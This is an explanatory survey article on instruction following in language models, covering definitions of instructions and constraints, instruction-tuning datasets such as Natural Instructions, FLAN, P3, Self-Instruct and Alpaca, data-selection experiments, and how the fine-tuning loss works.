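# Instruction following in language models: definitions, datasets and open problems

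## What is an instruction, and what does it mean to follow one?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out written instructions, including instructions for tasks that were absent from its training. Most uses of a chat assistant depend on it. When a user asks the model to translate a letter, shorten it or turn it into a table, the model receives the request only as text and has to produce what the text describes.

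A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. They may then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A prompt is text that someone gives the model when using it, and it does not change the parameters. *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021) credits Radford and colleagues (2019) with first proposing to give a model instructions as short prompts. People soon began adding a few worked examples to the prompt, a practice known as in-context learning.

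Pretraining alone does little to make a model follow instructions. In web text, the most likely continuation of "Write a thank-you letter to my aunt" may well be another writing exercise. *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2023) describes a mismatch between the training objective, which is to minimise errors in word prediction, and what users want, which is for the model to do as they ask. The remedy it surveys is instruction tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on pairs of instructions and reference answers.

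### From examples to descriptions

For a long time, people told a computer what a language task was by showing it examples. To sort restaurant reviews into good and bad, someone collected thousands of reviews, paid people to label each one, and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier could then sort reviews it had never seen, but it could not handle other kinds of text or answer other questions about the reviews. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2024) describes a move from this example-driven learning to instruction-driven learning, in which a written description of the task largely replaces the labels, and the system can take on new tasks as well as new instances of old ones. The paper gives two reasons for the move. First, labelled examples are expensive, and there may be none for a complicated or new task. Second, people would probably rather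 describe what they want than assemble a dataset first.

Lou and colleagues trace instruction following back to semantic parsers, programs that convert a sentence into a logical formula that a computer can execute. A parser for a card game turns "Move any top card to an empty free cell" into card(x) ∧ freecell(y). In such a system, "following an instruction" has a fairly exact meaning, because the computer either carries out the formula or fails to. But a parser for one card game can't handle other tasks, and Lou and colleagues consider a parser for every language task too hard to build. Language models work from the sentence without converting it into a formula. This lets them attempt almost any task, but it also makes it hard to say exactly when they have followed an instruction.

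The survey first appeared in March 2023, and *Computational Linguistics* published the final version in September 2024. It covers five questions: what a task instruction is and what types exist; how to feed instructions to a system; which datasets and metrics are popular; what factors influence and explain performance; and what challenges remain. It lists six open problems among those challenges: the loss of other abilities that alignment training can cause (the "alignment tax"); negated instructions such as "do not mention the price"; adversarial attacks that work through instructions; explaining why models follow instructions at all; the risk that a model learns to produce the expected output without following the instruction; and languages other than English.

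Zhang and colleagues have a narrower subject, the technique of instruction tuning. They review its datasets, the models trained with it, its extension to images, speech and video, its use in particular domains, more efficient ways of doing it, and criticism of it. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly covers data, fine-tuning and evaluation. Lou and colleagues treat instruction tuning as one means among several and focus more on what an instruction is. This wider scope is useful because a pretrained model with a well-chosen prompt can do some tasks without tuning, and a tuned model can still ignore much of what a user wrote.

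### Three ways to write a task down

Lou and colleagues describe instructions in terms of an input X, an output Y and a template T. X might be a restaurant review, and Y might be a label such as "positive" or a text of any form. T is text that expresses the task or merely joins X to Y. A template like "The input is … The output is …" contains no information about the task, so T need not be an instruction by itself. Their three types of instruction differ in what they combine with T.

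Take the review "The soup was cold and the waiter never came back", and the task of deciding whether the writer was satisfied. The NLI-oriented type (T + Y) borrows from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. The author of the instruction writes out each possible label as a statement:

> The writer of this review was satisfied.
>
> The writer of this review was dissatisfied.

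A model already trained on inference data takes the review as its premise and picks the statement that the review implies. An ordinary classifier would represent these labels only as the numbers 0 and 1. Here the wording of each label carries meaning, so adding a label such as "undecided" requires one new sentence and, ideally, no new training.

In the LLM-oriented type (T + X), the author wraps the input itself in a sentence with a gap:

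> The soup was cold and the waiter never came back. All in all, the evening was ____.

A language model fills a gap in the text with a word such as "awful", and a small lookup table called the verbaliser maps "awful" to "negative". Lou and colleagues use "prompt" only for this type, which is why they can argue that prompts are a special case of instructions, though people now commonly use the word for any text they give a model. The format resembles pretraining, in which models fill gaps or continue sentences, but it is less convenient for people, who have to search for wording that works. The most effective wording can look like nonsense to a human reader.

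The human-oriented type (T plus optional examples) is the kind of text that researchers write for paid annotators on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk:

> Task: judging restaurant reviews. Definition: read the review and decide whether the writer was satisfied with the visit. Answer "positive" or "negative". Things to avoid: do not judge by single words; a writer who praises the bread and promises never to return was not satisfied. Example: "Lovely staff, and we'll be back in May." Answer: positive.

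The review follows as a separate item, and someone can replace it without changing the instruction. Early models performed poorly on such instructions. Lou and colleagues report that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, did poorly on Mechanical Turk instructions without fine-tuning, and that models such as T5, OPT and Llama could follow them on new tasks after fine-tuning on many different task instructions.

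Lou and colleagues say that all three types rely on indirect supervision. In machine learning, supervision is the information about right answers that a model gets from its training data. Labeling restaurant reviews would provide direct supervision for the restaurant task. Indirect supervision comes from data gathered for another purpose. The NLI-oriented form uses existing inference datasets, whose sentence pairs may never mention food. The gap-filling form uses the pretraining text, where complaints about waiters tend to appear near words like "awful". The human-oriented form uses a large collection of other tasks, each with its own description and correct answers, from which a model can learn how descriptions relate to answers in general.

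This is also why Lou and colleagues expect the most from the human-oriented form. Inference and gap-filling are each a single source task, and whoever writes an instruction has to recast the target task as one of them. That is easy for sentiment classification but hard for extracting every person, employer and date from a contract into linked records. They write that a model that learns from many described tasks can "ideally" generalise to any unseen textual task. The qualification matters because such generalisation assumes training tasks varied enough to cover what users will later ask for, which no definition can guarantee.

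The formal definitions from 2025 and 2026 assume that an instruction is an ordinary written request, which is closest to the scheme's human-oriented type. They do not include the gap-filling template.

### An instruction as a task plus constraints

Lou and colleagues' notation of X, Y and T has no separate symbol for the conditions that people attach to a request, such as negations, warnings and restrictions on the form of the answer. These are part of the template, T. Lou and colleagues do observe that models tend to miss such conditions when the instruction is joined to the input in one long string, which is the usual way to supply it.

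Later researchers moved the conditions to the centre. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, define an instruction q as a task description x together with a set of constraints c₁ to cₙ. A model follows the instruction if its output y meets every constraint. They take this criterion from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, who introduced the benchmark IFEval. As a formula:

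$$\text{followed}(q, y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(q, y, c_i)$$

The function 𝕀 is 1 if the output meets constraint cᵢ and 0 if it does not. The definition multiplies these values, so a single 0 makes the result 0.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues divide constraints into hard and soft according to the method of checking. A deterministic rule or a short program can check a hard constraint, such as a word limit. A soft constraint, such as a required style, needs judgement about meaning, and they use a second language model, called a judge model, to check whether the answer complies.

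Consider the request "Summarise this article in three bullet points, in French, in a neutral tone". The task x is to summarise the article. The constraints are:

- c₁, three bullet points. This is hard: a program counts the lines that begin with a bullet mark.
- c₂, in French. This is hard too, since software can identify the language of a text, though somebody has to decide what it should do with an English company name or a quotation.
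- c₃, a neutral tone. This is soft. Zhou and colleagues kept to conditions that a program can verify, and they name "write with a funny tone" as a request whose standard is unclear.

Suppose the model returns three bullets in French, and one of them states as fact that a minister's plan is *désastreux*. The values are 1, 1 and 0, so the model has not followed the instruction. Averaging the values would give this answer two thirds, the same score as four neutral bullets in French or three neutral bullets in English, even though a reader who knows only French could use the four French bullets but not the English ones. Zhang, Yao and colleagues raise the same objection to averages as a training signal, which is that quite different failures can get equal scores.

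Researchers disagree about which constraints are hard and which are soft. Zhang, Yao and colleagues count format as hard. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts the structure of an answer as soft, along with style and method, and only length and keywords as hard. A request for three bullet points could therefore be classed as either. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of 642 constraints for coding agents, instead sorts constraints into three classes by how they are checked. A deterministic check can be a text pattern, a match on the structure of the code or a test that two files agree. In a rubric check, a judge model applies written criteria. A subjective check, for something like aesthetic fluency, needs a human, so the benchmark leaves such constraints out of its scores. These classes make it clearer that the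 labels describe the available checker, not how difficult a constraint is for the model or how much the user cares about it. A soft constraint can become hard when someone writes a program that can check it.

The all-or-nothing rule also assumes that an answer either meets a constraint or does not. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a judge prompt that labels each constraint as binary or continuous. Exact formatting is binary and scores 0 or 1, while level of detail is continuous and can score anything in between. A neutral tone looks continuous as well. If a judge gives the French summary 0.8 for neutrality, someone has to choose a cut-off before the all-or-nothing rule can be applied, and that choice partly determines how well the model appears to follow instructions.

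### Where the definitions fail

Two notions of following are now on the table. For Lou and colleagues, the aim is that the system reaches the right output Y for the input X by following the instruction. That wording uses the very term it should explain, so in practice success means a correct output. For Zhang, Yao and colleagues, success means that the output meets every constraint. Four possible answers to the French request separate the two:

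| Answer | Correct summary? | All constraints met? | What the user wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accurate, neutral bullets in French | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Five accurate, neutral bullets in French | Yes | No | Nearly |
| Three neutral bullets in French that misreport the article's main finding | No | Yes | No |
| Three accurate, neutral bullets in French of 150 words each, for a user who is making a slide | Yes | Yes | No |

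The answer with five bullets is a good summary, and an evaluator who compares it with a reference summary would probably rate it highly. Under the constraint definition, it fails as completely as an answer in the wrong language. That judgment is right if another program reads the answer and expects exactly three items, but too harsh if the reader is a person who wanted the gist, because the extra bullets do them little harm.

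A deeper problem with judging by the output alone is that a model can produce the right output without using the instruction. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) trained several models on natural language inference with more than 30 handwritten templates, some of which described the task properly while others were misleading or irrelevant. With only a few training examples, the models often learned just as fast from the misleading and irrelevant templates as from the good ones, and the choice of answer words mattered more than the meaning of the template. The evidence was mixed for instruction-tuned models given no examples. Results from 2021 models are poor evidence about current ones, but a correct answer still shows only that a model could do the task. To find out whether it followed the instruction, one has to change the instruction and see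 whether the answer changes to match.

The misreported summary is the more serious case for the constraint definition. In the formula of Zhang, Yao and colleagues, the task description x is part of the instruction but is missing from the product. Read literally, this means three neutral French bullets about a different article would count as following the instruction. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) has no separate task term. It treats the instruction as entailing a set of constraints, and the goal is the most probable answer that satisfies all of them. The probability term offers some protection because it favours answers that fit the request, but a probable answer can still be false. The obvious fix is to add the task as another constraint ("the answer is an accurate summary of this article"), but that constraint is soft, and in many requests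 it would be the hardest one to judge.

Qi and colleagues tested how much this omission matters in practice. They took problems in mathematics, question answering and programming that a model had already solved, and identified five properties of its successful answer: length, a keyword, method, style and structure. Then they added these properties to the request as constraints and ran the model again. In principle, the model could have repeated its old answer, which met every constraint and solved the problem. They call the share of problems that the model still solves its SustainScore.

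When constraints were added, none of the 21 models tested still solved every problem it had solved without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, still solving 91.4% of those problems on average over the three domains and 85.0% on questions that require facts from several sources. GPT-4.1 mini met 90.9% of the constraints in IFEval and solved 77.1% of the programming problems without constraints, but with the five constraints added, it solved only 50.8% of the ones it had solved before. Among the failures, Qi and colleagues commonly found either that the constraints had disrupted the model's reasoning or that the model had found the core solution but left the output incomplete or in the wrong form.

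Only part of the loss comes from the constraints. A longer request may be harder in itself, and a model may by chance fail a problem it solved before. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of length by paraphrasing the original requests to match the length of the constrained ones. On mathematics, six models kept 92.6% to 97.9% with the long paraphrase and 86.5% to 91.3% with the constraints, which leaves roughly 3 to 8 percentage points per model for the constraints to explain. Some constraints are also wrong, since in a manual check only 195 of 200 matched the original answer. If errors are independent at that rate, about one in eight sets of five constraints contains one that the original answer did not meet. Neither effect comes close to explaining a loss of half the programming problems, but small differences between models in mathematics are unreliable.

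The experiment also measures something slightly different from what the misreported summary describes. SustainScore records whether the model still solves the task, regardless of whether it meets the constraints, so some of the failed answers may also have broken constraints. The experiment does show that adding constraints can make a model fail a task it would otherwise solve, and that an evaluator who checks only the constraints would miss this failure.

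The 150-word bullets satisfy both definitions, since the summary is correct and every stated condition holds, but the user still can't use it for the slide. Literal checks can also reject acceptable answers. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that must end an email with a particular postscript and does so in bold type. A simple text comparison rejects the answer because of the formatting marks, while almost any reader would accept it.

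Counting unwritten constraints ("short enough for a slide") along with written ones would bring the constraint definition closer to how a good human assistant works, but the model and its evaluator would both have to guess those constraints from context, and they may guess differently. A model that guesses wrong can also override something the user did ask for. In many products, developers also give the model standing instructions, which are placed ahead of the user's message. Judging whether the model followed its instructions then requires first deciding whose take priority.

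## What data are models trained on to follow instructions?

An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of records, each with an instruction, a reference answer and usually an input that the instruction applies to. Lou and colleagues sort these datasets by whether people or language models made them. The division is not strict, because parts of the same record can come from different sources. In some "human" datasets, people wrote only the instructions and took the inputs and answers from older research data. In some "model-generated" datasets, a person typed the request and a model wrote only the reply.

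### Datasets written by people

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, made training data out of the instructions that researchers write for paid annotators, or crowdworkers. They obtained the texts from the creators of nine datasets, mostly for question answering, and cut each text into its smallest steps. One of the nine, QASC, yielded separate tasks for writing a topic word, a fact, a question, a correct answer and an incorrect answer. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. (Lou and colleagues list 620,000 examples, which does not match the creators' own count.)

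All the tasks use the same set of fields. An invented record in this format, for the task of writing an incorrect answer, might look like this:

> **Title:** Writing an incorrect answer
>
> **Definition:** Read the passage and the question. Write an answer that is wrong but believable.
>
> **Things to avoid:** Do not reword the correct answer.
>
> **Emphasis and caution:** Your answer must be the same kind of thing as the correct one.
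>
> **Negative example:** "When did the ferry sink?" "Blue." Reason: nobody would believe it. Suggestion: give a year close to the real one.
>
> **Input:** The bridge opened in 1932. When did the bridge open?
>
> **Output:** 1923

The team spent between 5 and 34 hours preparing each task. Independent annotators then answered 240 examples from 12 of the tasks and got more than 96% right, which suggests that the instructions contain nearly everything a person needs to do the tasks.

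*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra et al., 2022) expanded Natural Instructions through a public call. Eighty-eight contributors, including students doing a class project, submitted tasks on GitHub. A script checked each submission, and one or two other contributors reviewed it, typically over four to six rounds. Crowdworkers also commented on the English instructions. The dataset has 1,616 tasks of 76 types, with about 5 million examples. More than a third of the tasks involve languages other than English. The records are simpler than those in Natural Instructions. Each contains a definition, some correct and incorrect examples with explanations, an input, and a list of acceptable outputs.

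Other teams started from existing datasets and wrote instructions for them. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google Research built FLAN from 62 public datasets and wrote ten instruction templates by hand for each. Up to three of the ten reverse the task, so a dataset of film reviews labelled by sentiment also produces requests to write a review.

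The Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, applies the same idea with many more authors. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, report that 36 contributors from 24 institutions had written 2,073 templates for 177 English datasets. Nayak, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *PromptSource*, describe the software the contributors used. A template is a small function that takes one row of a dataset and returns an instruction and an answer. Suppose a row from an inference dataset contains these three fields:

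- premise: "A woman is selling fish from a cart."
- hypothesis: "The woman is outdoors."
- label: 1, meaning that the premise leaves the question open

One P3 template reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and maps the three possible labels to "yes", "maybe" and "no". For each row of a dataset, the software inserts the two sentences into the question and records the word for that row's label as the answer. One template can therefore turn a whole dataset into instruction data, which is why such collections can reach millions of examples with only a few thousand distinct instructions.

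Natural Instructions differs from FLAN and P3 in more than size, as Mishra and colleagues point out. Its instructions were written before the answers, so they had to be complete. The FLAN and P3 templates were written for data that already had answers, so a template could work as training data even if it left out details that a human worker would have needed.

Task counts are also hard to compare. The 61 tasks in Natural Instructions come from only nine datasets. Lou and colleagues' table lists 62 tasks for FLAN, but each is a separate dataset, and Wei and colleagues group them into 12 kinds. *The Flan Collection* (2023) later merged the most popular public collections and added new templates. Lou and colleagues count 1,836 tasks and 15 million examples in it.

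Dolly and OpenAssistant, both from April 2023, are far smaller. Lou and colleagues list 15,000 examples for Dolly and 84,000 for OpenAssistant, which covers several languages. They give no number of tasks for either, and explain that some datasets come without one because user requests are so varied. Almost every record in such data is its own task, so the data cannot be organised as thousands of inputs under one instruction.

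### How Self-Instruct generates instructions

People are slow at writing instructions, and they tend to think of tasks that researchers already study. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had a model write them instead. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, without any instruction tuning. The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Seed tasks.** The authors and their labmates write 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one example.
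2. **New instructions.** The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and puts them in a prompt. GPT-3 continues the list with new ones.
3. **Sorting.** GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction describes a classification task, meaning one with a small fixed set of answers. The prompt shows it 31 sorted examples.
4. **Inputs and answers.** For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input and then the answer. For classification tasks, it writes the possible labels first and then an input to fit each label.
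5. **Filtering.** The program discards a new instruction if it is too similar to one already in the pool, or if it contains words such as "image" or "graph" that point to something a text model can't process. It also removes duplicate examples, identical inputs with different answers, and answers that merely repeat the input. The surviving tasks go back into the pool for the next round.

Writing the label before the input gives classification tasks more varied labels. When GPT-3 wrote inputs first for a task such as detecting grammatical errors, it usually produced grammatical sentences, so nearly every example had the same label. The filter keeps a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures similarity from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The filter therefore removes near-copies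 but can miss paraphrases that use different words.

The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. One author then checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one example for each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the answer was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three parts were valid in 54% of cases, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, roughly 38,000 examples contain at least one fault.

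### What later datasets changed

Most successors to Self-Instruct changed which part of the record the model writes, or which model writes it.

Unnatural Instructions appeared at about the same time. It takes its seed tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and generates its examples with a version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Alpaca, from March 2023, keeps the Self-Instruct method for the requests but takes the answers from text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model. This is distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 had no stronger model to learn from, which partly explains its many wrong answers.

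WizardLM used a model to rewrite simple instructions into harder ones with several steps, a procedure called instruction evolution. MUFFIN collects many instructions for each input. A model trained on it can't work out the task from the input alone, because one news article might come with a request for a summary, a headline or a list of the people it mentions.

Dynosaur uses a model to write new instructions for the inputs and answers in existing research datasets, which costs less than generating whole records. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, also generate requests for existing answers, but their answers are human-written web pages. A model with a little instruction tuning generates a request that each page could answer, then selects the best pairs, and the researchers train a stronger model on those. After two rounds, their model outperformed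 every other LLaMA-based model on the Alpaca leaderboard that did not rely on distillation.

ShareGPT collected conversations from people who used ChatGPT for their own purposes, so humans wrote the requests and ChatGPT wrote the answers. The conversations have several turns, so a later request can depend on an earlier answer. Researchers used them to train models such as Vicuna.

In the table, the sizes of Natural Instructions, Super-NaturalInstructions, P3 and Self-Instruct are their creators' counts. The size given for WizardLM is that of a widely used version, and the other sizes are from Lou and colleagues.

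| Dataset | Size | Source of instructions | Source of answers | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | 61 tasks, 193,000 examples | Dataset creators | Crowdworkers | English |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 tasks, 5 million examples | 88 contributors | Mostly existing data | 55 languages |
| FLAN | 62 datasets, 4.4 million examples | Google researchers | Existing datasets | Mainly English |
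| P3 | 177 datasets, 2,073 templates | 36 contributors | Existing datasets | English |
| Dolly | 15,000 examples | People | People | English |
| OpenAssistant | 84,000 examples | People | People | Several |
| Self-Instruct | 82,439 examples | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | English |
| Unnatural Instructions | 64,000 examples | InstructGPT | InstructGPT | English |
| Alpaca | 52,000 examples | A model, by Self-Instruct | text-davinci-003 | English |
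| WizardLM | 70,000 examples | A model, from simpler requests | A model | English |
| Dynosaur | 5,740 tasks, 801,000 examples | ChatGPT | Existing datasets | English |
| MUFFIN | 68,000 examples | Models, several per input | Models | English |
| ShareGPT, as used for Vicuna | 76,000 examples | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | English |

### How much room the instructions leave for constraints

If an instruction is a task plus constraints, a model can learn to respect constraints from this data only where the instructions contain them. Instruction length is a rough guide to how often they could. Wang, Mishra and colleagues compared the average length of task definitions across datasets and found 134 words in Natural Instructions, 57 in their own dataset, 25 in PromptSource and 8 in FLAN. Self-Instruct's instructions average 16 words. About eight words are enough to ask "Is the sentiment of this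 review positive or negative?", but they leave little space for a length limit, a format and something to leave out.

Natural Instructions is the exception. Its definitions average 65.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), its "things to avoid" field 24.1, and its "emphasis and caution" field 45.0. About half of the text in these three parts is therefore warnings and points of emphasis, many of which would count as constraints. Super-NaturalInstructions dropped both fields, although contributors could still put a warning in the definition.

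The template collections contain one common kind of constraint, a list of permitted answers. FLAN appends such a list to its classification tasks, and Nayak and colleagues encouraged contributors to state the valid answers after finding that prompts without them tended to work worse. The P3 organisers also removed prompts that required explicit counting and replaced them with ordinary-language versions. This suited their goal of training models on language tasks, but it means that P3 offers little practice with requests like "answer in exactly three sentences", which are typical of the hard constraints that researchers now test.

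### Accurate answers or varied tasks?

Lou and colleagues describe the choice between human and model-generated data as a trade-off between quality and diversity. People make fewer errors than models but think of fewer kinds of task. The survey reports that mixing human and generated data can give better results than using either alone, and that there is no firm conclusion about whether quality or diversity matters more.

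The Self-Instruct experiments show why a general answer is hard to find. Wang, Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on their generated data, on P3 data and on Super-NaturalInstructions, using 50,000 examples from each of the human-written sets. They then tested the models on 119 research tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions that were absent from training. Scores are ROUGE-L against the reference answers, here out of 100:

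| Training data for GPT-3 | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| P3 | 37.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

Training on human-written data from the same collection as the test gave clearly the best results, which the authors attribute to the data's similarity to the test in style and formatting. But on 252 new requests modelled on everyday uses such as email and programming, the model trained on generated data beat both models trained on human-written data by a large margin. Nearly half of its training examples contained a fault, so the right kind of variety seems to have mattered more than accuracy.

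The second test somewhat favours Self-Instruct, because members of the same team wrote the seed tasks and the test requests, and the people who wrote the requests also rated the answers. In the first test, some of the large gain over untrained GPT-3 must come from learning where an answer ends. Untrained GPT-3 often did not stop after answering and went on to produce irrelevant text, which lowers its ROUGE-L score.

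More accurate answers still help when the tasks stay the same. The team kept its generated instructions and inputs, replaced all the answers with new ones from text-davinci-003, and trained GPT-3 again. The new model did 10% better on the everyday requests. This is the cleanest comparison of the group because only the answers changed. Alpaca made essentially the same change.

Adding examples helped less as the training set grew. Performance on the everyday requests almost levelled off after 16,000 generated instructions, and performance on the research tasks did so after a few hundred. In 2023, *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment*, by Chunting Zhou, Pengfei Liu and colleagues, took this idea much further with a training set of just 1,000 examples. If a small set is enough, the problem becomes how to choose the examples well.

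### Selecting a tenth of the data

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, test whether a program can make that choice. They start from a measure called instruction-following difficulty:

$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)}$$

PPL is perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under the model. The numerator is the perplexity of answer y after instruction x, and the denominator is its perplexity with no instruction. A ratio near 1 means the instruction did little to make the answer more likely.

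To score a candidate record, the program finds the 32 most similar instructions in the dataset, groups them into five clusters and takes the most complex one from each. It then places the candidate in the prompt as a worked example and measures how much the difficulty of those five instructions falls. A drop counts for more when the instruction is less similar to the candidate. Finally, the program ranks the records by score and keeps the best, skipping any that closely resemble one it has already kept.

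Records that are difficult for a model are not especially useful as examples. In Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, the top tenth of records by difficulty and the top tenth by usefulness share 10.1% of their records, about the overlap expected by chance. The paper's abstract describes the relationship between difficulty and usefulness as negative, but the paper reports positive rank correlations over the full datasets, 0.39 for Alpaca-GPT4 and 0.26 for WizardLM.

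Han and Huang trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the selected tenth of each dataset and compared them with the same models trained on the full datasets. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, usually preferred the answers of the models trained on less data. With Alpaca-GPT4, their wins exceeded their losses by 21.5% of the test prompts for Llama and 26.1% for Mistral. Four competing selection methods also beat training on the full datasets, and the subsets did better on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. So far, the results favour LIMA's side of the argument.

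On IFEval, the benchmark of constraints that a program can check, the full datasets won in all four combinations of model and dataset. These are the scores where the models trained on Alpaca-GPT4, averaged over IFEval's four measures:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca-GPT4 | 48.83 | 41.74 |
| Best selected tenth | 42.37 | 38.35 |
| Worst selected tenth | 34.11 | 32.77 |

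Models trained on these subsets wrote answers that a judge preferred, but they also missed more word limits, keywords and formats. A judge that rates answers for helpfulness and detail may not detect a broken constraint, or may not penalize it. Han and Huang conclude that instruction following depends more on the amount and coverage of the data than on its quality.

Their experiment can't fully support that conclusion. Every model went through its training data three times, so the models with the full datasets also received about ten times as many updates. More training, rather than wider coverage, could explain part of the gap. The IFEval comparison also lacks a model trained on a random tenth of the data, so it can't show whether the selection methods discard useful constraints or whether any subset of that size would do as badly.

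The WizardLM scores suggest another explanation. Five Llama models trained on a tenth of WizardLM, at most about 7,000 records, scored between 49.05 and 52.11 on IFEval, and all of them beat the Llama model trained on the whole of Alpaca-GPT4. Mistral models trained on a tenth of WizardLM scored between 47.75 and 48.48, against 41.74 for the one trained on all of Alpaca-GPT4. These results suggest that the amount of data is not what matters most. A plausible cause is that WizardLM's evolved instructions ask for more things at once and so give a model more practice at meeting conditions, but this is uncertain because the two datasets also differ in their answers.

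Both datasets date from 2023, and researchers were still using them for such comparisons in 2026. Han and Huang note that they did not test Tülu 3, a substantially larger open collection from 2024. It is therefore unknown whether a selected tenth of it would show the same loss on IFEval.

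## How does training on example answers teach a model to follow instructions?

Once developers have a dataset, they have to decide how to give the model the instruction and which errors to penalise during training. Lou and colleagues describe three ways researchers have supplied the instruction: translating it into a formal command, joining it to the input as one text, and converting it into part of the model.

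### Three ways to supply an instruction

A semantic parser, like the one for card games, translates an instruction into a formula that ordinary software executes, but it works only within its own small domain. Researchers used this approach mainly for human-computer interaction, such as playing football games. Later parsers learned partly from feedback, such as whether a formula gave the right result when run, so people didn't have to write the correct formula for every training sentence. Anyone who can read the formula can see how the parser interpreted the sentence, an advantage that later methods lost.

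Joining the texts is much cruder. For the restaurant reviews, a developer writes the task definition, any worked examples, the review and the word "Answer:", in that order, and the model continues the text. This format doesn't separate the definition from the review, which may be why models tend to miss warnings and restrictions in the combined text.

The third option is a hypernetwork, a network that generates parameters for another network. It takes the definition as input and produces parameters, which the developer inserts into a second model. The second model then processes only the reviews. With a thousand reviews, the system can process the definition once instead of a thousand times. Lou and colleagues report that, in the studies they cite, hypernetworks generalised better than joined text and ran more efficiently. However, hypernetwork training is unstable, and the parameters have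 to suit the design of the model that receives them.

Joining the instruction and the input into one text became standard, probably because it is convenient. A pretrained language model already continues text, so it needs no new component, and developers can fine-tune it with the same kind of word prediction they used in pretraining. They can also add an extra example or a long document as more text. But this format requires a lot of fine-tuning, since models without that training did poorly on instructions presented this way.

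### What the training penalises

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For instruction tuning on k pairs of instructions and responses, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, define it as an average over the pairs:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, xᵢ is an instruction together with any input, and yᵢ is its reference response. The term p is the probability that the model gives to that response after reading the instruction. The model writes one token at a time, so the loss for a single response y to an instruction x is a sum over its tokens:

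$$-\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log p_{\theta}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The training loss covers only the response tokens. The instruction affects every prediction, but the model is not penalized for failing to predict the instruction itself. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) calls this loss masking and treats it as normal practice. Masking is optional, though, and Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues (2024) in which training on both the instruction and the response gave better results.

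Suppose the instruction is "Name the capital of France in lower-case letters" and the reference answer is "paris" followed by an end marker. The model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Paris" and 0.2 to "paris". After "paris", it assigns 0.9 to the end marker. The loss is −ln 0.2 − ln 0.9, or about 1.71. If training raises the probability of "paris" to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.33.

If every answer in the dataset is in lower case, a model can reach the same low loss by obeying the instruction "in lower-case letters" or by always writing in lower case, so the loss doesn't show which it has learned. The model needs to use the words of the instruction only if the dataset includes answers in both styles, each with a matching instruction.

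### More tasks or larger models?

Researchers test whether such training generalises by holding back some tasks and then testing the model on them. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) list how tasks were split between training and testing for three early models. FLAN was trained on the Google dataset of the same name, T0 on the P3 templates, and Tk-Instruct on Super-NaturalInstructions.

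| Model | Training tasks | Held-out test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 38 | 24 |
| T0 | 39 | 11 |
| Tk-Instruct | 756 | 119 |

According to Lou and colleagues, FLAN and T0 handled instructions for new tasks better than models without instruction tuning. Tk-Instruct then seemed to show that training on a larger set of tasks could improve performance much further. On the Super-NaturalInstructions test, the 11-billion-parameter version of Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 in ROUGE-L, compared with 32.3 for T0.

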